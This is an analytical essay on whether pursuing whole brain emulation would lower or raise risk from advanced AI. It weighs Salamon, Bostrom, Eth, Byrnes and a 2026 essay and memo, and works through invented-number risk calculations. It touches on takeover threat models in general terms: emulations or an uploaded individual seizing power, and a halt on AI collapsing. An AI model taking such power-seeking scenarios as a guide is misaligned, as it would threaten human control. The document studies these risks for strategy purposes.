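Sandberg's model makes the conflict with Salamon's plan more precise. In the 56 percent of runs where hardware was the last requirement to be met, running one emulation at human speed took the project's whole budget, so nobody could have run one a thousand times faster. The lead time in Salamon's plan was available at the start only in some of the other runs, where there could be very little warning. Emulations could run faster later, as chips got cheaper, but by then rivals might have emulations too.

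This makes it hard to get the benefits of both arguments at once. Slow, expensive hardware improves the chance of getting through the emulation period safely, but emulated researchers can then do little extra work on AGI before somebody builds it. They can do much more on fast, plentiful hardware, provided the world survives their arrival. Getting both benefits would require a middle case, in which hardware is good enough to run a useful research staff but too limited for a sudden takeover.

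Salamon's plan also depends on good security, which Eckersley and Sandberg worried about. An emulation is a very large file. A rival who steals it gets the whole technology, and if the rival has comparable computers, a four-year lead disappears in the time it takes to copy the file.

### Open science or a single owner

Openness lets more people check the software for mistakes. It also spreads the ability to emulate brains among many groups, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest. Eckersley made a similar point about AI in 2015, when he said private development at large companies could concentrate power in a few hands. He thought any downsides of openness had to be weighed against this risk.

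If computers are insecure, openness also helps thieves. Stolen chips are of little use for running emulated workers without emulation software, which an open project would give away. Secrecy is a weak remedy because people who can't protect their chips probably can't protect their code either. It would delay thieves, perhaps by a few years, and the value of that delay depends on what the owner does with it.

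PHP's history shows that making code open-source is not enough by itself. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, and Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that the small team of maintainers had known about the issue. Outsiders eventually demonstrated the danger, but an open emulation project would also need enough staff to repair what outsiders find.

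The opposite policy would be to regulate emulation heavily or leave it to a single owner. The best argument for this is that nobody should rush to alter emulated minds, and it is much easier to get one owner to hold back than a hundred. People who mostly fear accidents will therefore tend to prefer a monopoly, but those who mostly fear a tyrant will not, since a tyrant would want one. At the 2019 workshop, Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, described that danger by imagining a single malicious person who becomes all-powerful after being uploaded.

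The speakers there also disagreed about who should control AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for broad democratic control, because the companies and armies that now control AI did not get control by being wise. Wiley replied in his summary that crowds can easily turn into mobs.

A project could publish its scanning methods and animal models while guarding its working human emulations. This would preserve much of the benefit of outside checking and let the project release the emulations later. Publishing an emulation can't be undone, which is a good reason to stop short of full openness as long as computers are as insecure as the PHP case suggests, even for someone who shares Eckersley and Sandberg's hopes.

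Publishing even the early research has another possible drawback, because AI developers can read it too. Koene and Sandberg discussed this in 2019 and concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI very much. Wiley explained that a project may be able to copy what neurons do at a low level without learning how they produce intelligence together.

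## Would research on emulation bring dangerous AI first?

Salamon's main doubt about her own plan was that the research it called for could produce brain-like AI instead. In her 2011 talk, she said that the three things emulation needs (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the one where extra funding could help. She left open whether that funding would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more.

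Developers of brain-like AI have an easier job than an emulation project, which has to get nearly everything right. They can stop studying the brain as soon as they find a useful trick, and use ordinary engineering for the rest. Although a good model of a neuron is a long way from a mind, much as a transistor is a long way from an AI program, evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to connect them.

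The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on such questions after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The group saw only about a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. Even so, its best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. The deciding factor was that emulation research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The organisers admitted many flaws in how they had collected opinions, so this is weak evidence.

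### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom took up the problem in *Superintelligence* in 2014 and summarised his view the same year in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation. He expected a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, to come before a faithful one. He thought the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before that.

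He also thought brain-like AI was the most dangerous kind. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that brain-like AI would be messier than de novo AGI, so it would be harder to give it the goals its makers want. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person scanned. Safety therefore falls at first as AI becomes more like a human brain, and rises only near a full copy. A project that stalls most of the way to emulation could leave the world worse off than if it had never started.

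Bostrom's other argument applies even if the project succeeds. De novo AGI would still follow emulation, as Salamon had accepted, and could become more powerful because the brain's design doesn't limit it. The world would then face two dangerous transitions instead of the one it would face by going straight to AGI.

Eth replied that the first transition would probably be the smaller risk, since the world already had seven billion minds of human ability and none had taken over. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom himself saw reasons to expect an easier second transition. AGI would be less of a shock in a world already full of fast emulations, and the emulations, being closer to it in ability, might control it better. He concluded that emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that it was unclear whether this would make up for having a second.

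An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose going straight to de novo AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 5 percent risk and the AGI that emulated researchers then build carries 10 percent. The chance of surviving both emulation and the later AGI is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5 percent, which is 5.5 percentage points lower than going straight to AGI.

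Now suppose that a push for emulation might produce brain-like AI instead, with a 30 percent risk. If the chance of this failure is q, the risk from pushing is

0.145 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.145 + 0.155q.

This is below 20 percent only if q is less than 0.055 / 0.155, or about 35 percent. The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Invented assumptions | Total risk with emulation first | Push pays if the chance of brain-like AI is below |
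|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.5% | 35% |
| Brain-like AI carries 25% risk, not 30% | 14.5% | 52% |
| AGI after emulation carries 14% risk, not 10% | 18.3% | 15% |
| Emulation itself carries 10% risk, not 5% | 19% | 9% |

So even someone who thinks it would be safer for emulation to come first should oppose pushing for emulation research if the safety advantage is small and the research is likely to produce brain-like AI as a by-product.

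The example assumes that the push decides what arrives first. In 2026 it would most likely change nothing, because de novo AI is so far ahead, so the comparison depends on the few cases where the push does change the outcome. With the original numbers, a switch from de novo AGI to emulation lowers the risk by 5.5 points, and a switch from de novo AGI to brain-like AI raises it by 10. To lower the risk overall, the push has to be more than about 1.8 times as likely to cause the first switch as the second.

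### Tools that help emulation more

Eth's answer was to fund tools that emulation needs more than brain-like AI does. He proposed nanoscale neural probes, many of which would work at once to record what happens inside synapses in a living brain. Electron microscopes can't do this because they need dead tissue, and MRI is far too coarse.

Eth argued that an emulation project needs this detail because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Developers of brain-like AI mostly need general principles and can engineer the rest. Better probes would therefore mainly help emulation, whereas general neuroscience without them would favour brain-like AI.

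Eth conceded that probes would also make brain-like AI more likely to arrive before de novo AGI. He thought they might still make brain-like AI less likely to come first, because he expected it to arrive close to emulation and further from de novo AGI. Suppose that without probes, brain-like AI would arrive two years before emulation and ten years after de novo AGI. If probes speed up emulation by six years and brain-like AI by three, emulation arrives before brain-like AI, but brain-like AI still arrives after de novo AGI.

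In that example de novo AGI still comes first, as it probably would today, so the probes would not have changed the outcome. The probes would matter if governments halted de novo AI, because emulation and brain-like AI would then be competing mainly with each other. Eth was probably right that emulation needs recordings from living brains, given how little the worm's wiring reveals about its behaviour. But those recordings might also show how synapses change as an animal learns, which would be useful to developers of brain-like AI.

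### Partial emulations come first

A 2026 essay on LessWrong makes a broader case against emulation research. Its author thinks that a faithful emulation would be very good for humanity, perhaps good enough to end the danger from AI, but that research towards one is harmful by default. Solving nearly all the problems would be great, the author argues, but a project that makes progress is much more likely to solve between 5 and 95 percent of them, which would be bad.

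The argument starts from the many things an emulation has to reproduce, including different cell types, brain regions and processes that last from milliseconds to days. Some are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can reproduce a person. AI developers can enlarge such a partial emulation and train it for their own purposes. They have more money and computers than neuroscientists, and their job is to find uses for such ideas.

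Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways to avoid this, including using machine learning wherever measurements are missing. If nobody can measure how a certain synapse changes overnight, engineers could train an artificial rule until the whole model behaves sensibly. The essay argues that it is much easier to find a rule that works than to find the one a human brain uses. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds, then slowly become something else as it learns. Filling gaps this way increases the model's capability more than its likeness to a human, and gives AI developers a method they can copy. The separately trained walking controllers of Eon's fly are a harmless example.

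A project could also leave out learning altogether, which would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model. But the essay's author thinks the result, a copy that stays human for about a minute, would be only about as useful as a modern language model. In the discussion below the essay, the author guessed that a large organisation of copies might start to be useful if each could work for five or ten hours, and that a month would probably be enough. A copy that lasts a month needs most of the brain's learning mechanisms, so a project can't leave them out and still get the benefit Salamon wanted.

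A single closed project could also, in principle, reach emulation without publishing anything. It would have to keep the secret for many years while building something more complex than anything people have ever made. Staff would leave, and even the news that a method works would help others reproduce it.

The essay concedes that neuroscience may not have given AI much so far, which it attributes to neuroscience not having got very far. That may be true, but then the historical record can't confirm the argument. There is better evidence that people intend to use the brain's methods in AI. The essay cites Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Schons also counts some spillover as a reason to do the research, because he values brain emulations as a way to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

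### The case for going ahead

Some supporters of emulation still treat it as a question of AI strategy. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk on that subject by Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety, alongside talks on how to model the brain.

In the discussion of the 2026 essay, one supporter argued that emulation is safer to develop than AI because progress is easier to check. Researchers can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, then move on to monkeys, and find most of the mistakes before they emulate a human. The supporter added that an emulated mouse would not take over the world, however long it ran. The essay's author replied that the danger is that someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it as an AI.

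The same supporter thought spillover hardly mattered, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience and will reach superintelligence anyway unless governments stop them. This is a good argument against worrying much about spillover if the race to AGI continues, but in that case emulation would come too late to help. The plan makes sense only if an emulation would have some important ability that AI still lacks, and researchers would probably reproduce part of that ability in a computer before they finished the emulation. Supporters therefore can't easily claim both that emulation would be decisive and that its by-products would be useless to AI developers.

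They could say that emulation's decisive advantage is trustworthiness, which partial emulations wouldn't have. Emulation would then be desirable even if it were no more capable than AI. But that wouldn't make the by-products safe, since a trustworthy emulation still has to be able to learn and reason.

### Mapping human drives before human learning

The more persuasive reply is that "emulation research" is too broad a category to judge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, had already made this case in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), where he asked whether better maps of the brain's wiring would make the arrival of AGI safer.

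His answer depends on his theory that the brain has two kinds of machinery. The cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain much of the machinery for innate drives, such as hunger and the social instincts. If researchers work out the learning algorithms first, people will be able to build brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes wants them to understand the drives first, preferably long before the learning algorithms. He complains that nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the learning algorithms first.

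A connectome could help correct this because it reveals different things about the two kinds of machinery. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned, much as the weights of a trained AI model do. It shows little about how the learning happened, and scientists have already studied small pieces of cortex in great detail. A map of the hundreds of specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem would be new and useful. Researchers know the hunger circuits well because of obesity, but they have had little reason to trace most of the others.

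A reply to the 2026 essay made the same argument. It estimated that there are a few thousand specialised groups of neurons and that scientists carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Scientists have mapped cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex, but these don't include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. The circuits in those structures could offer clues about how to design the rewards used to train AI. Developers now rely heavily on people giving a model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, which trains its outward behaviour.

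It is less clear how much a map of human drives would help with the AI that companies are building. In 2023, Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, and AGI to need learning methods closer to the brain's. That looks less likely now that AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories. If de novo AGI comes from today's methods, developers may have no obvious place to put a copy of the circuit for compassion. The research would be much more valuable if brain-like AI arrived first.

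Byrnes thought emulation before AGI was desirable but unrealistic. He expected researchers to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AGI before they could emulate anyone. Collecting a complete human connectome in advance might shorten the time between the two. He thought that with luck and very good secrecy, the people who first understood the algorithms might have a few years in which only emulations existed. But brain-like AGI could use artificial parts for whatever researchers still didn't understand, and an emulation might need data that a connectome doesn't contain. He therefore supported Eon's plan to map brains but doubted its plan to simulate them.

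The 2026 essay accepted part of this. A project that only mapped connections wouldn't produce an emulation by itself, and its author did not know whether it would help AI developers. But a project that aims to emulate a whole person has to include the cortex, and publishing the map would probably make it easier for others to build partial emulations.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the value of extra time before AGI. The essay's author thinks AGI is probably more than 20 years away and wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 percent chance of solving alignment. The defender of brain mapping thinks AGI will probably come sooner, and doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research worldwide. On that view, long projects need to start now, because a basic human connectome may not be ready until 2040 or 2050 and researchers will need years to make sense of it. Both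 consider speeding up AI a serious harm, but only the defender thinks a connectome could justify it.

### How large the effects are

The 2026 memo that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour also estimates the effects of a donor spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. The memo's author expects the spending to speed up AI by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

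The benefit is small too. The memo's author assumes that emulation will come after AGI, and that AGI would redo most of the earlier research quickly. The hardest problem is working out how neurons change as they learn, and solving it may require something close to AGI. The money would therefore bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days.

Those nine days would matter mainly if governments had halted further AI development and the halt was about to collapse. Suppose emulation takes 12 months to build after the halt begins, and the halt has the same chance of collapsing every month. The nine days help only if the halt lasts 12 months without them but would have ended within the next nine days. The chance of this is highest when halts last 12 months on average, and even then it is about

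0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.9 percent.

The memo's author lowers this to 0.3 percent, since the timing probably won't be ideal. The author then allows a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10 percent chance that the world would agree to a halt in that case, and a 10-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. Multiplied together, these give

0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

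so $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

This result is unfavourable for emulation when compared with the one-day acceleration of AI. If losing a year of preparation raised the risk by 0.11 percentage points, losing a day would raise it by three in a million and cancel the whole benefit. Many people who worry about AI think losing a year would raise the risk by far more than that. The inputs are guesses, and the benefit could easily be ten times larger, but so could the harm. A donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI would need a more specific reason to fund emulation, such as Byrnes's reason for mapping the hypothalamus.

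The memo and the essay are compatible, although one finds a tiny harm and the other a serious one. The memo estimates the average effect of a donation that will probably achieve little, while the essay considers what happens if a project makes real progress. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also averages out to about a day.

A global halt is the main situation in which emulation could arrive in time to matter, but it is also when a new idea from studying the brain would be most dangerous. Governments can monitor large data centres much more easily than small experiments and theoretical work. If emulation research continued during a halt, it could give people outside those data centres a new way to build AGI, and so help to end the halt that emulation depends on.
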